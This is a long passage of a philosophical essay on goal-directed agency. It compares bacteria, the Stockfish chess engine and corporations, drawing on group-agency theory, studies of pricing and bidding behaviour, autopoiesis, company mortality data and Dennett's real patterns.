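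This is a good reason not to sacrifice employees to the good of the firm. It doesn't show that a firm has no goals, because a torpedo has a goal and feels nothing. Another remark in *The Principles of Sociology* is more relevant to goals. Cells influence each other through direct physical signals, while people who aren't in contact coordinate through language. Someone who receives an order in words can understand what it is for and object to it. A cancer cell escapes control without any view of what the body is doing, whereas an engineer who reports her employer for faking a safety test judges what the company is doing by a standard she learned elsewhere, perhaps from her professional association.

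Company law limits the damage when owners leave. In *The Conversable Responsible Corporation*, Philip Pettit points to asset lock-in, which means shareholders can sell their shares if they find a buyer but can't take their capital out. The company keeps its factory when an owner leaves, but its staff can quit, so it has to keep giving them reasons to come to work.

A proposal for companies run by AI systems shows what human staff contribute. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes "A-corps", companies that people would own and AIs would run, and that could hold property and make contracts. An AI manager would hold a digital certificate that makes an act count as the company's, and it could pass limited powers to other AIs. A subordinate with different aims might spend the company's money on them, so the manager would have reason to test candidates and share control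 only with AIs that have the same goals. Companies that chose badly would tend to run out of money and computing power. Arbel and colleagues therefore expect the surviving A-corps to have coherent goals, though this is only a forecast so far. A human manager can't copy a trusted colleague and has to hire people with aims and loyalties from the rest of their lives. That probably makes an ordinary company less single-minded than an A-corp would be, but somebody in it may also notice that a plan is wrong and refuse to carry it out.

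### Doing without the corporate agent

Suppose a chain of shops matches its rivals' prices wherever it can still cover its costs, because its directors think losing customers would cost more than cutting prices. A rival cuts the price of a kettle from 30 to 27. Anna, who sets the chain's kettle prices, notices this and changes the chain's price to 27. We could say that the chain cut its price to protect its profit, or we could describe only what Anna and her colleagues did.

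The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling would have preferred the second description. Their 1976 paper on managers' incentives called the firm a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts among individuals. Anna's contract pays her to keep prices competitive, the suppliers have agreed terms, and the shareholders have a claim on whatever is left over. The kettle's price results from these arrangements, much as the price of wheat results from a market, and nobody thinks the wheat market has the goal of making wheat cheaper.

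The comparison with a market is weak in one respect, because a corporation has people whose job is to correct mistakes. If Anna overlooks the rival's price, her supervisor will see sales falling and ask her why. Nobody in the wheat market has the job of bringing the price back to a set level. Jensen and Meckling explain well why Anna matches the price, but their explanation leaves open whether the corporation as a whole steers towards a goal. A corporation held together by contracts can still have a steering mechanism, as a bacterium held together by chemical bonds can.

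The philosopher Kirk Ludwig has worked out in detail how to translate talk of corporate action into talk of people. When a family pushes a car up a hill, each member contributes to a single act of pushing, and the family is not an additional pusher. Corporations are more complicated because one person can act for many, which Ludwig explains through roles. Anna can set the chain's price because many people accept rules under which whoever has her job may do so. "The chain cut the price" then means that a person in the right role changed it under those rules. The translation still works when Ben takes over Anna's role.

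This settles who acted, but it is less helpful for predicting what will happen next. We can infer from Anna's role that she may change the price, but not that she will choose 27 over 28. To predict her choice, we also need to know the policy and its purpose. Ludwig could include these in the translation as something the people in the roles have agreed to work towards.

Lars Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, argues that individuals stay in control even when a group's official view differs from its members' views. He borrows Dennett's principle that we should attribute no more intelligence to a system than we need to understand its behaviour. If the members' aims explain what a group does, we don't need to attribute a mind to the group as well. List and Pettit think we do need to, because of cases like that of the three directors who vote their company into building a factory none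 of them wants. Moen replies that somebody had to put the premises on the agenda. A chairman who mainly wants to stop the factory can put only the factory to the vote, while one who mainly wants the board to endorse his view of demand can put the premises to the vote and accept the factory as a side effect.

The other directors can vote tactically, as Director A could by lying about the loan. With three or more possible outcomes, every voting rule except a dictatorship gives somebody a reason, in some situations, to vote tactically or manipulate the agenda. Moen considers the pattern of views used in the proof of List and Pettit's theorem, in which one member accepts both premises, while the other two each accept a different one and so reject the conclusion.

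If these two care most about the conclusion, it fails whether the group votes on the premises or on the conclusion, because they will vote against even premises they believe. If each cares most about getting her own premise accepted, the conclusion passes either way. They support it even when the vote is only on the conclusion, since rejecting it would cast doubt on the premises. Moen infers that the members' preferences, not the voting rule, determine the result.

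That holds only if the two members care about the same kind of thing. Suppose one cares most about the conclusion and the other about her premise. By the same reasoning, if the group votes on the premises, the first member votes against both, one of them loses its majority, and the conclusion fails. If the group votes on the conclusion, it passes because the second member now supports it. So the outcome depends on the rule. Moen can still treat the rule as part of the surroundings in which individuals choose, but an explanation that left it out would be wrong.

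Moen argued in his earlier paper that tactical voting can also give a group false beliefs. Suppose all three members of a product committee know that a rival's phone is better, but two of them want to keep their own phone in production. They vote that the rival's phone is no better, and this becomes the company's official view. An outsider who treats the company as a rational agent will wrongly expect it to believe what the evidence plainly shows. To understand why he was wrong, he has to look at the company's members.

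People also hold convenient false beliefs, but Moen thinks their case differs from the company's, because we can usually explain a person's mistake by finding that the facts were hard for him to get. The committee's members have the facts and keep them out of the vote. But once the outsider has read the minutes, he can predict that the company will keep spending money on its phone, without knowing what any member privately thinks.

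Moen does not object to saying that a company wants something, but he considers such talk a useful fiction. It can be a figure of speech, a way of giving authority to a decision, or a simplified model, like the models in international relations that treat each country as one decision-maker.

### Pettit's middle position

Pettit agrees that some groups need no agent beyond their members. *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Leo Townsend, 2013) explains how he distinguishes his view from two older ones. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century political philosopher, held that people form a group agent by authorising somebody to speak and act for them all. List and Pettit call this a "redundant realism", because a full description of the individuals would leave nothing out. For example, if a company's founder decides everything, the company's decision to cut prices is simply her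 decision. The second view, which Pettit traces to the influence of Hegel, adds some force that brings the group to life, and he finds this mysterious.

In Pettit's account, a group agent consists only of people and the way they are organised. He thinks describing only the individuals starts to leave something out when a group has to keep its views consistent and sometimes overrides its members to do so.

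A group doesn't always need consistent views. In Townsend's example, a television station asks three viewers whether it should show diving in place of one of two programmes. Most want the diving, but most also want to keep *Game of Thrones*, and most want to keep *Mad Men*. These views conflict, but nobody has made a mistake, because each majority consists of different people and the three have nothing to decide together. If they bought the station, they would need to settle on one schedule for the evening.

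To become an agent, a group has to adopt a procedure for forming its own views, but Townsend asks how it can adopt anything before it is an agent. He suggests that a group becomes one partly because other people recognise it as one. The puzzle seems manageable for corporations, because the founders can agree on the procedures as individuals.

### The same price cut with different staff

Calling the chain of shops an agent is most useful when its staff change. Suppose Anna leaves in March, her supervisor retires in May, and a year later everyone in the pricing department is new. A rival cuts the price of its toaster from 40 to 36, and the chain matches it. Perfect knowledge of Anna's mind would not explain why, but someone who knew the chain's pricing policy would have expected it.

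List and Pettit compare this with the brain. Different patterns of neural activity can carry out the same intention, so anyone who looks only at neurons will miss what a person is trying to do. Moen rejects the comparison because people act strategically and neurons don't. His objection matters when people gain by departing from the policy, as the phone committee did. But if Anna has nothing to gain by acting strategically, her ability to do so hardly affects the price of kettles.

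In 2009 List and the philosopher Peter Menzies made this kind of argument more exact with a definition of what it is for one thing to make a difference to another. They were writing about minds and brains, but the definition also works for companies. It has two conditions:

- If the cause is present, in this situation or one very like it, the effect occurs.
- If the cause is absent and as little else as possible changes, the effect doesn't occur.

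If Anna had been ill on Tuesday and had not decided to change the price of the kettle, Ben would have changed it, so her decision fails the second condition. Without the policy, the price would have stayed at 30, so the policy meets both conditions. The answer is reversed in other cases, such as when Anna mistypes the price and the kettles sell for 2.70 until lunchtime. Her slip meets both conditions, but the policy fails the first, since on almost any other morning it would have led to a price of 27.

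Someone who agrees with Ludwig could reply that the policy is a fact about people. If we replace "Anna decides to match the price" with "someone in the pricing department follows the matching rule", the new statement mentions only individuals and also meets both conditions. This reply seems right. The definition rules out any one person's state of mind as the explanation, but it doesn't establish a corporate mind in addition to the people, their roles and their rules. However, anyone who gives this reply has to describe the rule, the people it applies to, and the checks that correct a careless employee, and in doing so they also describe how the chain pursues its goal.

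Apple's break with its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985 shows how the two descriptions can compete. Kuipers (2012), in *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, argues that Apple could not have fired Jobs if the company and its founder had been the same agent. That is true, but it proves less than he thinks, because a walking club can also expel its founder if enough members outvote him.

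Kuipers acknowledges that the episode can also be described as politics among Apple's senior managers. Which description explains more depends on what would have happened with other managers. If Jobs lost because of who was friends with whom, the politics explains more. If almost any group of managers would have pushed him out because the Macintosh was selling badly, the company's need for sales explains more.

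List and Pettit hold that some groups are agents in their own right and that the human beings inside them remain complete agents. The philosopher Carol Rovane considers this combination unstable. She thinks nobody is a single rational agent by nature. An agent forms when thoughts come to share one point of view from which to deliberate, and that takes effort. This can happen across a whole human life, within part of one, or across several people. When it happens across a group, some of the thoughts in each member's head belong to the group's point of view. The member can then no longer be one agent throughout her life, though she may still be a smaller one for part of it.

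On this account, Anna's reasoning on Tuesday morning ("they're at 27, so we should be too") belongs to the chain, while her doubts that evening about how anyone can make a kettle so cheaply are her own. Many people will recognise something like this from their own jobs, but Anna can also bring her doubts to the office. If she learns that the kettles come from a factory that uses forced labour, she may refuse to go along, having weighed the chain's reasons and her own together, as a single agent would. Rovane could consistently answer that the chain is only partly a group agent, but that would make most companies partial agents at best, since nearly all of them employ people who might do the same. List and Pettit's position fits Anna better, because it allows for a company with a steady policy whose staff can still refuse to follow it.

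### How well profit-seeking predicts what companies do

If treating a corporation as an agent mainly helps with prediction, the value of doing so depends on how often the predictions are correct. Researchers usually can't tell whether a company is making as much profit as it could, because they don't know its costs. The Texas electricity market is an exception, because companies submitted hourly bids stating how much power they would supply at each price, and economists could work out what the power cost to produce.

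Hortaçsu and Puller (2008), in *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions*, compared the companies' bids with the most profitable ones. A company has usually sold much of its power in advance, at a fixed price. If it sells more on the spot market, it lowers the price of everything it sells there. To make the most money, it should choose an amount for which

price − marginal cost = x / b

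Here the marginal cost is the cost of producing one more unit, x is the amount the company sells beyond its contracts, and b is how much less of the company's power the market buys when the price rises by a dollar.

Suppose a company's power costs $30 per megawatt-hour, and it can sell 20 × (40 − price) megawatt-hours beyond its contracts. It makes the most profit, $500, by selling 100 megawatt-hours at $35, which fits the formula, since 35 − 30 = 100/20. If the company offers only 10 megawatt-hours, the price is $39.50 and it makes $95, or 19% of that maximum. Economists call such a bid too steep, because the price has to rise a lot before the company offers a little more.

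The companies with the most at stake came close to the ideal. Over the first year and a half, Reliant, one of the largest, made 79% of the extra profit it could have made by selling beyond its contracts. The five lowest-ranked sellers made between 5% and 13%. One was the city of Garland's utility, which has no shareholders, but the other four were companies.

Smaller companies in general bid far too steeply. Hortacsu and Puller's working paper, *Understanding Strategic Bidding in Restructured Electricity Markets*, reports that collusion, grid bottlenecks and the cost of adjusting power plants could not explain this. The steep bids also made the whole market less efficient, because power from cheap plants went unsold while more expensive plants ran.

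A small company that bids badly may still be seeking profit, because a skilled trader's salary could exceed what better bids would bring in. Hortacsu and Puller suggest that the amount at stake affects how willing and able companies are to bid strategically. But one could excuse any mistake as too expensive to avoid, so the explanation is only convincing with an estimate of what avoiding the mistake would have cost.

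In *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2019) estimated how far each company's bids in the same market anticipated its rivals' bids. In their model, the simplest bidders ignore their rivals, slightly better ones respond to the simplest, and so on up. A company's size and its managers' education both affected how sophisticated its bids were. If a small company's bids depend on who manages it, knowing that it wants profit isn't enough to predict them. The bids of a large company with a trading desk probably depend less on any one person.

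Retail chains fit the profit-seeking model in one respect and not in another. In 2019 the economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow published a study of 73 American chains of supermarkets, drugstores and discount shops. In the simplest theory, the most profitable price is cost × e/(e − 1), where e is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. If a product costs the shop 2, the most profitable price is 3.00 when e is 3, and 3.33 when customers are less sensitive to price and e is 2.5.

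Most of the chains charged nearly the same price in all their shops, although the customers differed widely. DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimated that this cost the median chain $16 million in profit a year. Price differences between chains, however, were broadly consistent with chains seeking profit. An analyst who assumes that chains seek profit will therefore be fairly good at guessing which chain is expensive but bad at guessing how its prices vary from shop to shop.

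People in the industry often attributed uniform prices to concern for the brand's image and to managers' inertia. Protecting the image could serve the chain's profit, because customers who discover that they pay more than people across town may go elsewhere. Inertia has more to do with the managers' own interests, since setting prices for each shop is a lot of work and a manager who does what the chain did last year takes little risk.

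Sometimes a mistake comes from how departments' work combines. Ali Hortaçsu, Olivia Natan and three colleagues (2024) studied a large American airline and found that inputs from several teams introduced biases into its pricing program. They calculated that correcting the biases one at a time would have had little effect, while correcting them all at once would have raised prices. Someone who examined each team separately could easily miss this, because the effect of one team's error depended on the other teams' errors.

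Other researchers have tested whether a company's policies change with the person in charge. Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar (2003) tracked top managers who moved from one large American company to another and found that they took habits with them, such as a taste for acquisitions or debt. But boards often choose a new chief executive because they want a different policy. Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce (2013) looked separately at chief executives who had left for reasons such as death, illness or ordinary retirement. After these departures, company policies changed no more than usual. They changed more when the board had replaced the chief executive for other reasons, so some of what looks like a new chief executive's personal style is probably what the board hired her for.

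## Does pursuing goals require being alive?

Some philosophers think that only something that has to keep itself in existence can have goals of its own, and that living things are the clearest examples. A bacterium dies if it runs out of food, and a company closes for good if it runs out of money, but the chess engine Stockfish can lose every game it plays and be in exactly the same condition afterwards. These philosophers think this difference matters more than how well each of the three steers towards a result.

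### Something that has to be done

A stone can go on existing without doing anything, but an *E. coli* cell falls apart if it stops taking in energy and replacing its parts, because its proteins wear out and its membrane leaks. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought goals come from this need for upkeep. *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) quotes his remark about metabolism that "'To be' is its intrinsic goal."

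The argument depends on the possibility of failure. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of physics, but anything that pursues a goal can fail to reach it, so there must be a standard its behaviour can fall short of. For a clock, people supply that standard. A clock that runs ten minutes slow still obeys physics, and it is wrong only because somebody wants to know the time. A cell that can't repair its membrane ceases to exist whether or not anyone has a use for it, so things can go badly for the cell itself.

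This would explain why the inverted mutants of *Salmonella* seem to be making a mistake when they swim away from the food they need to survive.

### A system that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the word "autopoiesis" for the process by which a system continuously produces its own parts and boundary. In *E. coli*, enzymes make the lipids and proteins of the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and their raw materials together, which lets the enzymes keep making membrane. If either fails, the other does too. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than the parts of the factory itself.

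Autopoiesis isn't enough for pursuing a goal, though. Some bacteria live inside the cells of other organisms, which supply everything they need. *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?* (Stapleton and Froese, 2015) uses these bacteria to illustrate how a system could maintain itself in very stable surroundings without having to move. If the surroundings changed, a system that could do nothing else would die.

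Ezequiel Di Paolo therefore added another requirement, adaptivity. An adaptive system can detect that it is heading for a breakdown and act in time to prevent it, either by changing its internal workings or by moving somewhere better. Tomczyk (2024), in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, explains that Di Paolo treats autopoiesis as all or nothing, while adaptivity comes in degrees. A candle flame has neither property. It keeps itself going by melting the wax it burns, but it doesn't burn more slowly when the wax runs low.

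### Three conditions for being an agent

Barandiaran and colleagues built on these ideas to define an agent. They set three conditions and illustrate each with something that fails it:

- Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A gas in a container doesn't, because only the container holds it together.
- Interactional asymmetry: the system is the source of its own activity. A kitten isn't when its mother warms it, although it benefits from the warmth.
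- Normativity: the system regulates its activity by norms that arise from its own organisation. The tremors of a person with Parkinson's disease come from within her body, but they don't serve any such norm.

Being the source of an activity can't mean supplying its energy, because a gliding bird gets its energy from the air. The test that Rosenblueth and colleagues proposed had the same problem. Statistical measures of influence have a similar one, because gravity moves someone who dives off a cliff in almost the same way as someone who falls off it, even though only the diver is doing something.

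Barandiaran and colleagues start from the fact that a system S and its environment E always affect each other. In simplified form:

dS/dt = F(S, E)

dE/dt = G(S, E)

Nothing in these two equations makes S the agent rather than E. What makes the difference is that an agent can also change p, the conditions under which the two interact:

Δp = H(S)

The diver's leg muscles, which are part of S, push her off the rock and change the conditions from solid ground to free fall. Gravity causes nearly all of her motion after that, but she started the fall. A bird does something similar when it tilts a wing, as does a bacterium when it reverses a motor. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the line between a condition and an ordinary variable is often the modeller's choice, so the equations alone don't identify agents.

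Normativity ties goals to existence. In their full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. The norms are whatever the network needs to continue, and a goal belongs to the system because missing it threatens the network. The threat can be indirect, as when an animal gets hungry and eats long before it risks starving.

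By this standard the ball in the valley has no goal, because nothing happens to the ball if it never reaches the bottom. More generally, Barandiaran (2025) says in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency* that goals take the place of equilibria in agents.

The definition doesn't mention being alive. Barandiaran and colleagues think that being alive in conditions that call for regulation is sufficient for agency but not necessary. In their view, an agent needs an organisation that keeps itself going much as a living cell does, but the processes in that organisation could also be habits or patterns of brain activity.

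### Applying the conditions

Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a bacterium meets all three conditions, but in their example the bacterium's metabolism controls its swimming. *E. coli* mostly follows receptor signals when it swims towards sugar. This usually helps feed the cell, so it still fits the definition's wording. However, they also say that a subsystem acts as an outside constraint on the agent if it follows a fixed norm regardless of the state of the rest of the system. They leave open how to classify a reflex that works independently of the rest of the organism but benefits it.

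A bacterium's best-known behaviour, swimming towards sugar, looks a lot like such a reflex. Its response to oxygen is a safer example, because it depends partly on the cell's own energy supply. The bacterium as a whole still passes the test, since it makes and repairs itself and regulates what crosses its membrane.

Stockfish is not an agent under Barandiaran and colleagues' definition, which expressly excludes systems that only optimise a function fixed from outside, as a chess engine does. Losing a game does it no harm. It also doesn't mark itself off as an individual, since the same program can run on a phone and a server at once, and whether that is one engine or two depends on why somebody is asking.

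Adding a penalty for losing wouldn't change this. If a tournament organiser deleted every engine that lost, Stockfish's existence would depend on winning, but it would have no way to respond to the danger. It would play exactly as before, and nothing it computed would help to maintain or repair the program.

A corporation is harder to classify. It has to pay wages and rent, and creditors can close it down if it doesn't. Suppose a company has 12 million in the bank and loses 1 million a month, so it can last a year. The finance director notices, stops hiring and cuts the monthly loss to half a million, which gives the company two years. The company has detected a trend towards breakdown and acted in time, as adaptivity requires.

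A flock of starlings can't do badly and then take steps to recover. In a well-known computer simulation, birds form a flock if each avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' velocity and stays close to them. Stapleton and Froese argue that such a flock either exists or doesn't, with no condition in between. An ant colony can do badly, for example by running low on food or getting too hot, and the ants then change what they do. The company with a year's money left resembles the colony more than the flock. Stapleton and Froese also point out that institutions outlast their members and may have legal standing of their own, and they think such institutions could be agents.

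Yet a corporation doesn't always pursue its own survival. Film producers often set up a company to make a single film and close it when its work is done. Similarly, if a company is worth 30 million if it keeps operating, but its land and machines would sell for 50 million, directors who pursue profit for the owners will sell everything and shut it down. In both cases, the company's existence is only a means to its goal. Jonas's argument fits managers who keep a failing business open against its owners' interests better than it fits managers who do what the owners want.

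### Own goals and borrowed goals

These arguments suggest a distinction between a system's own goals and borrowed ones. A goal is a system's own if the standard of success comes from what the system needs to keep itself going, and borrowed if somebody else supplies that standard. Stockfish's goal of winning is borrowed, because it comes from its programmers and users. A company may have both kinds, since it pursues profit for its owners but also needs money to keep operating.

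But a system can pursue a goal that someone else gave it. A locksmith who opens a door for a customer is trying to open it, although the customer is the one who wants to get in. Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025), considers the view that artificial agency is parasitic on human agency, and replies that even on this view, artificial agents can act. Stockfish adjusts its moves as the position changes in order to reach checkmate, regardless of who chose that goal.

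A system's own continued existence also can't be the only source of its goals, even in bacteria. Some strains of *E. coli* make colicins, toxins that kill competing bacteria. A cell typically releases them by bursting, which kills the cell but benefits its relatives, because they are immune.

People pose a similar difficulty. Somebody who plays chess on Sunday afternoons wants to win, but she will be fine if she loses. Barandiaran and colleagues can reply that people also have self-sustaining habits and social roles, and that losing may threaten those. This may be true of a professional, but it seems forced for somebody who plays once a year on holiday and still tries hard to win.

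The philosopher Ruth Millikan offers another source for the standard. In her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, a thing's function is roughly what earlier things of its kind did that explains why they were copied. A heart's function is to pump blood, not to make a thumping noise, because pumping is what helped earlier animals leave descendants. Genes for releasing colicin spread because the toxin killed competitors of the cells' relatives, so the function of the bursting is to kill those competitors. The inverted mutant's circuit descends from circuits that led cells to food, so its function is to do the same, and it fails.

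On this account, a thing doesn't have to be alive to have a function. Stockfish's developers test a proposed change by having the new version play thousands of games against the old one, and they generally keep changes that help it win. Much of the code is there today because it helped win games, so winning is Stockfish's function. Millikan also allows a thing to derive a function from its maker's intentions, and Stockfish's developers intend it to win.

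Suppose chance produced a perfect molecular copy of an *E. coli* cell. It would swim, feed and divide, but on Millikan's account its parts would have no functions, because nothing had selected them. Millikan accepts this odd consequence. It seems more natural to say, as Barandiaran and colleagues' definition implies, that the cell would have goals from the start, because it would have to keep itself going.

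History also identifies a function, which isn't the same as a goal. It explains why swimming towards methyl-aspartate wastes the cell's effort, but the cell is still steering towards it.

### Being goal-directed and being self-directed

Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control* (2024), hold that something can pursue goals without being alive. They use Nagel's two tests for goal-directedness: whether a thing recovers after a disturbance, and whether it succeeds from different starting points. A homing torpedo passes both, so by these tests it is as goal-directed as a bacterium.

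In their theory, the guidance comes from a larger field that surrounds the system. For the bacterium this is the gradient of food, and for the torpedo it would be the sound spreading out from the ship. One of their main examples is the dung beetle, which hurries away from the pile with a ball of dung before another beetle can steal it. It uses the polarised light of the sky to keep a straight course. When researchers fitted beetles with small shields that blocked their view of the sky, the beetles could no longer find their way from the pile, even though their brains and legs still worked, because they had lost the field that guided them.

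Babcock and McShea accept that this makes a rock falling down a well goal-directed too, though only minimally. But they think the rock lacks self-direction, a distinction they illustrate with two swimmers moving away from a beach. A current is carrying one of them out against her will, while the other is swimming out to get away from some noisy children. Both movements are goal-directed, but only the second swimmer directs herself, because her wish for quiet controls her movements.

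According to Babcock and McShea, a system is an agent to the extent that larger structures inside it control smaller ones. A bacterium has a few layers of control, a beetle has more, and a person has many more. This definition doesn't require life. They count a hurricane as an agent to some degree because the rotation of the whole storm directs the eye and the wall of cloud around it.

The distinction is useful because the rock and the torpedo differ in what goes on inside them. But Babcock and McShea also conclude that a bacterium wandering without a gradient until it starves has more agency than one following a gradient towards food, since nothing outside it limits where it goes. They regard this as a strength of their theory, because organisms do best when they give up some of their independence to their surroundings. Their "agency" therefore measures independence, and a system can have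 more of it while pursuing its goals less successfully.

The theory is also an awkward fit for a chess engine. Stockfish chooses moves by comparing possible future positions, most of which never occur, and no surrounding field guides it to checkmate. Calling its evaluation function an internal field would add little to what a programmer already knows.

### Is a corporation alive?

A corporation takes in materials and energy, replaces its staff and machines, and sometimes splits into two companies, much as an organism takes in food, replaces its cells and reproduces. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann went further and argued that social systems are literally autopoietic, meaning that they produce their own parts. He held that these parts are communications, which produce more communications. An order leads to an invoice, the invoice to a complaint, and the complaint to a corrected invoice.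 A warehouse fire affects this sequence only when somebody reports it. A company doesn't produce the people in it, but Luhmann didn't count them as parts of the system.

Maturana and Varela disagreed with this. Varela preferred to keep "autopoiesis" for systems like cells, and used the broader term "autonomy" for other systems whose processes sustain one another. Maturana objected that Luhmann had left out the people who produce communications. Tomczyk reports similar criticism from John Mingers, who thinks Luhmann doesn't explain how communications arise from what people do. Mingers adds that people can leave a group or belong to several at once, so they don't form a clear boundary around it either.

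The critics have the better case, at least for companies. An invoice leads to a complaint only if somebody reads it, and if all the staff resigned, the exchange would stop. A bacterium makes the enzymes that keep its reactions going, whereas a company trains its clerks but doesn't make them. A company's boundary is less of a problem, because the law usually determines which debts and buildings belong to it.

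Tomczyk argues that a group can be an agent without being alive. The group's norms come from within it, because its members work out the rules that govern them by talking to each other. She thinks groups can meet all three of the conditions set by Barandiaran and colleagues, but only because of their living members. She makes the same argument about a person who works closely with a device. A correspondence chess player who checks her ideas with Stockfish and uses its output to decide what to check next would form a single agent with it, even though only the player is alive.

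Tomczyk gives the example of a queue, which can make people wait their turn although nobody in it could do so alone. This shows that a group can have norms, but Barandiaran and colleagues also require the norms to come from what the system needs to survive. Tomczyk herself finds it hard to say what goal a queue could have. The company that cuts costs to avoid running out of money is a much stronger example.

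Even if a group needn't be alive as a whole, her argument also leaves open whether something in it must be, since its living members may be what allows it to meet the conditions. Arbel and colleagues propose companies run by AI systems, which would be a better test. If one of them kept itself solvent for years without human staff, that would suggest the parts needn't be alive either, though people would still own the company.

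### Do companies grow old?

If corporations were like organisms, one might expect them to age. Before 2015 the evidence was contradictory, and according to the Santa Fe Institute, researchers disagreed about whether young or old companies were more likely to die. *The mortality of companies* (Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies from 1950 to 2009 and found that a company's risk of dying was roughly constant, whatever its age. In every sector, half the companies were typically gone after about ten years.

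With a constant risk and a half-life of exactly ten years, the share of companies left after t years is

S(t) = (1/2)^(t/10)

If companies had a constant half-life of ten years, 500 out of 1,000 would be left after ten years, 250 after twenty and about 8 after seventy. A company's risk of dying in any one year would be about 6.7% (1 − (1/2)^(1/10)), whether it was five years old or fifty.

British figures are roughly in line with this. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021) reports that 19 of 1,513 UK companies survived the seventy years from 1948. With a half-life of ten years, about 12 would have survived, and with a half-life of eleven years, about 18.

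Unlike a company's risk of dying, a person's doubles about every eight years from early adulthood, so it is around thirty times as high at 80 as at 40. This difference doesn't show that companies aren't alive, because the freshwater polyp hydra is an animal and its risk of dying hardly rises with age in the laboratory. Nor does a constant risk suggest that companies are alive, since radioactive atoms also have a constant risk of decaying.

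Individual companies may also become more likely to disappear as they age, even if the average risk stays constant. If some companies are weak from the start, they will tend to disappear early, which should lower the average risk among the survivors. A constant average may therefore mean that each company's own risk is rising with age.

New companies may follow a different pattern. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) draws on groups of more than 500,000 companies that started in the same year. Their risk of dying falls at first and begins to rise only after twenty or thirty years, much as a person's risk falls after birth and rises later in life. Companies have usually survived their riskiest years before they sell shares to the public, which may be why Daepp and colleagues didn't see the early fall. The later rise is less certain, because the oldest of the recent groups started in 1994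 and the data cover only its first 27 years.

"Death" also covers different events. A company can disappear from the stock market because it went bankrupt or because another company bought it. After a takeover, the same people may make the same products in the same factory, and the old owners may be richer than before. Still, with a yearly risk of nearly 7%, a listed company's existence is far from secure, and in that respect it is more like a bacterium than like Stockfish.

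### Different sciences, different definitions

The philosopher Edouard Machery argued in 2012 that looking for a single definition of life is either hopeless or pointless. If "life" is the everyday concept, a definition is unlikely to exist, because people don't seem to apply such concepts by checking necessary and sufficient conditions. If it is a scientific concept, different sciences need it for different purposes. Someone designing a Mars probe needs signs of life that an instrument can detect, someone studying the origin of life needs to know when chemistry turned into biology, and an evolutionary biologist may care most about whether a population can evolve. Machery saw no reason to expect these researchers to agree on one definition, or to make them adopt one.

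A 2025 survey by Reed Bender and colleagues fits his argument. They collected definitions of life from experts in several disciplines and used language models to compare them. The definitions formed a continuous range rather than two camps, with different experts stressing different features.

So whether pursuing goals requires life is a separate question for each feature of life. A torpedo can steer towards a target without metabolism, and Stockfish can play for a win without maintaining itself. Self-maintenance matters more to whether anything is at stake for the system itself. A system's standard of success can come from evolution, but a programmer can also supply one.

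| | Is it alive? | Does it keep itself in existence? | What does it steer towards? | Is the goal its own or borrowed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bacterium | Yes, by nearly every definition | Yes, it makes its own parts and boundary | Higher concentrations of attractants | Its own where the attractant meets a need of the cell, as oxygen can; less clearly for a useless imitation |
| Chess engine | No, by ordinary definitions | No, people store, copy and repair it | A won position, or a high score that stands in for one | Borrowed from programmers and users |
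| Corporation | Not in the strict sense of autopoiesis; arguable on looser definitions | Partly, through its members and the law | Often profit, sometimes revenue, growth or survival | Borrowed when it serves its owners; arguably its own when it acts to stay solvent |

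## Is goal pursuit a fact about the system or about the observer?

One analyst may think a corporation pursues profit while another thinks it pursues survival, and each may be able to explain nearly everything the corporation has done. One of them may be wrong about the corporation, or they may only have chosen different ways of describing it. Dennett's *True Believers* describes two similar views of a person's beliefs. For a realist, asking whether somebody has a particular belief is like asking whether he has a virus, because the answer lies inside him. For an interpretationist, it is more like asking whether he has style. Dennett thought both were partly right.

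### Patterns that are there to find

Dennett holds that to have beliefs and desires is simply to behave in ways that the intentional stance reliably predicts. People notice these beliefs and desires only by taking the stance, but their tastes don't determine whether their predictions come true. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his argument, he called this a "milder sort of realism".

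In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) compares beliefs to centres of gravity. A chair's centre of gravity is a weightless point that nobody could find by taking the chair apart, but it helps predict when the chair will tip over. Dennett reports that one philosopher attacked the comparison because centres of gravity are obviously fictions, and another because they are obviously real. He also defines the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, a point that is just as exact but useless. He thinks centres of gravity deserve to be called real because they help represent real forces.

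Dennett illustrates when a pattern is real with a picture of 900 dots in ten rows. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing any dots that break it is much shorter, at about 10 bits for each exception. With more exceptions, this description gets longer, until it is no shorter than the dot-by-dot one. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of that description.

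The same reasoning applies to a chess player. If every position has 30 legal moves, recording one move takes about 4.9 bits (log₂ 30), and recording 40 moves takes 196. Dennett remarks that the intentional stance can usually rule out only about ninety percent of the legal moves. If three remain, recording which one the player chose takes about 1.6 bits, or 63 bits for 40 moves. The record must also include the goal and the rules, stated once, and any moves that weren't among the three. "She is trying to win" therefore captures a real pattern, even though it rarely identifies a single move.

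Treating a system as an agent can greatly reduce the work needed to predict it. In the Game of Life, each cell in a grid turns on or off by a simple rule, depending on how many of its eight neighbours are on. In principle, a pattern of around ten trillion cells could work as a computer and play chess. An observer could predict its next move perfectly by applying the rule to every cell hundreds of thousands of times, but one who realised that it was playing chess could just look for a good move, at the risk of sometimes being wrong.

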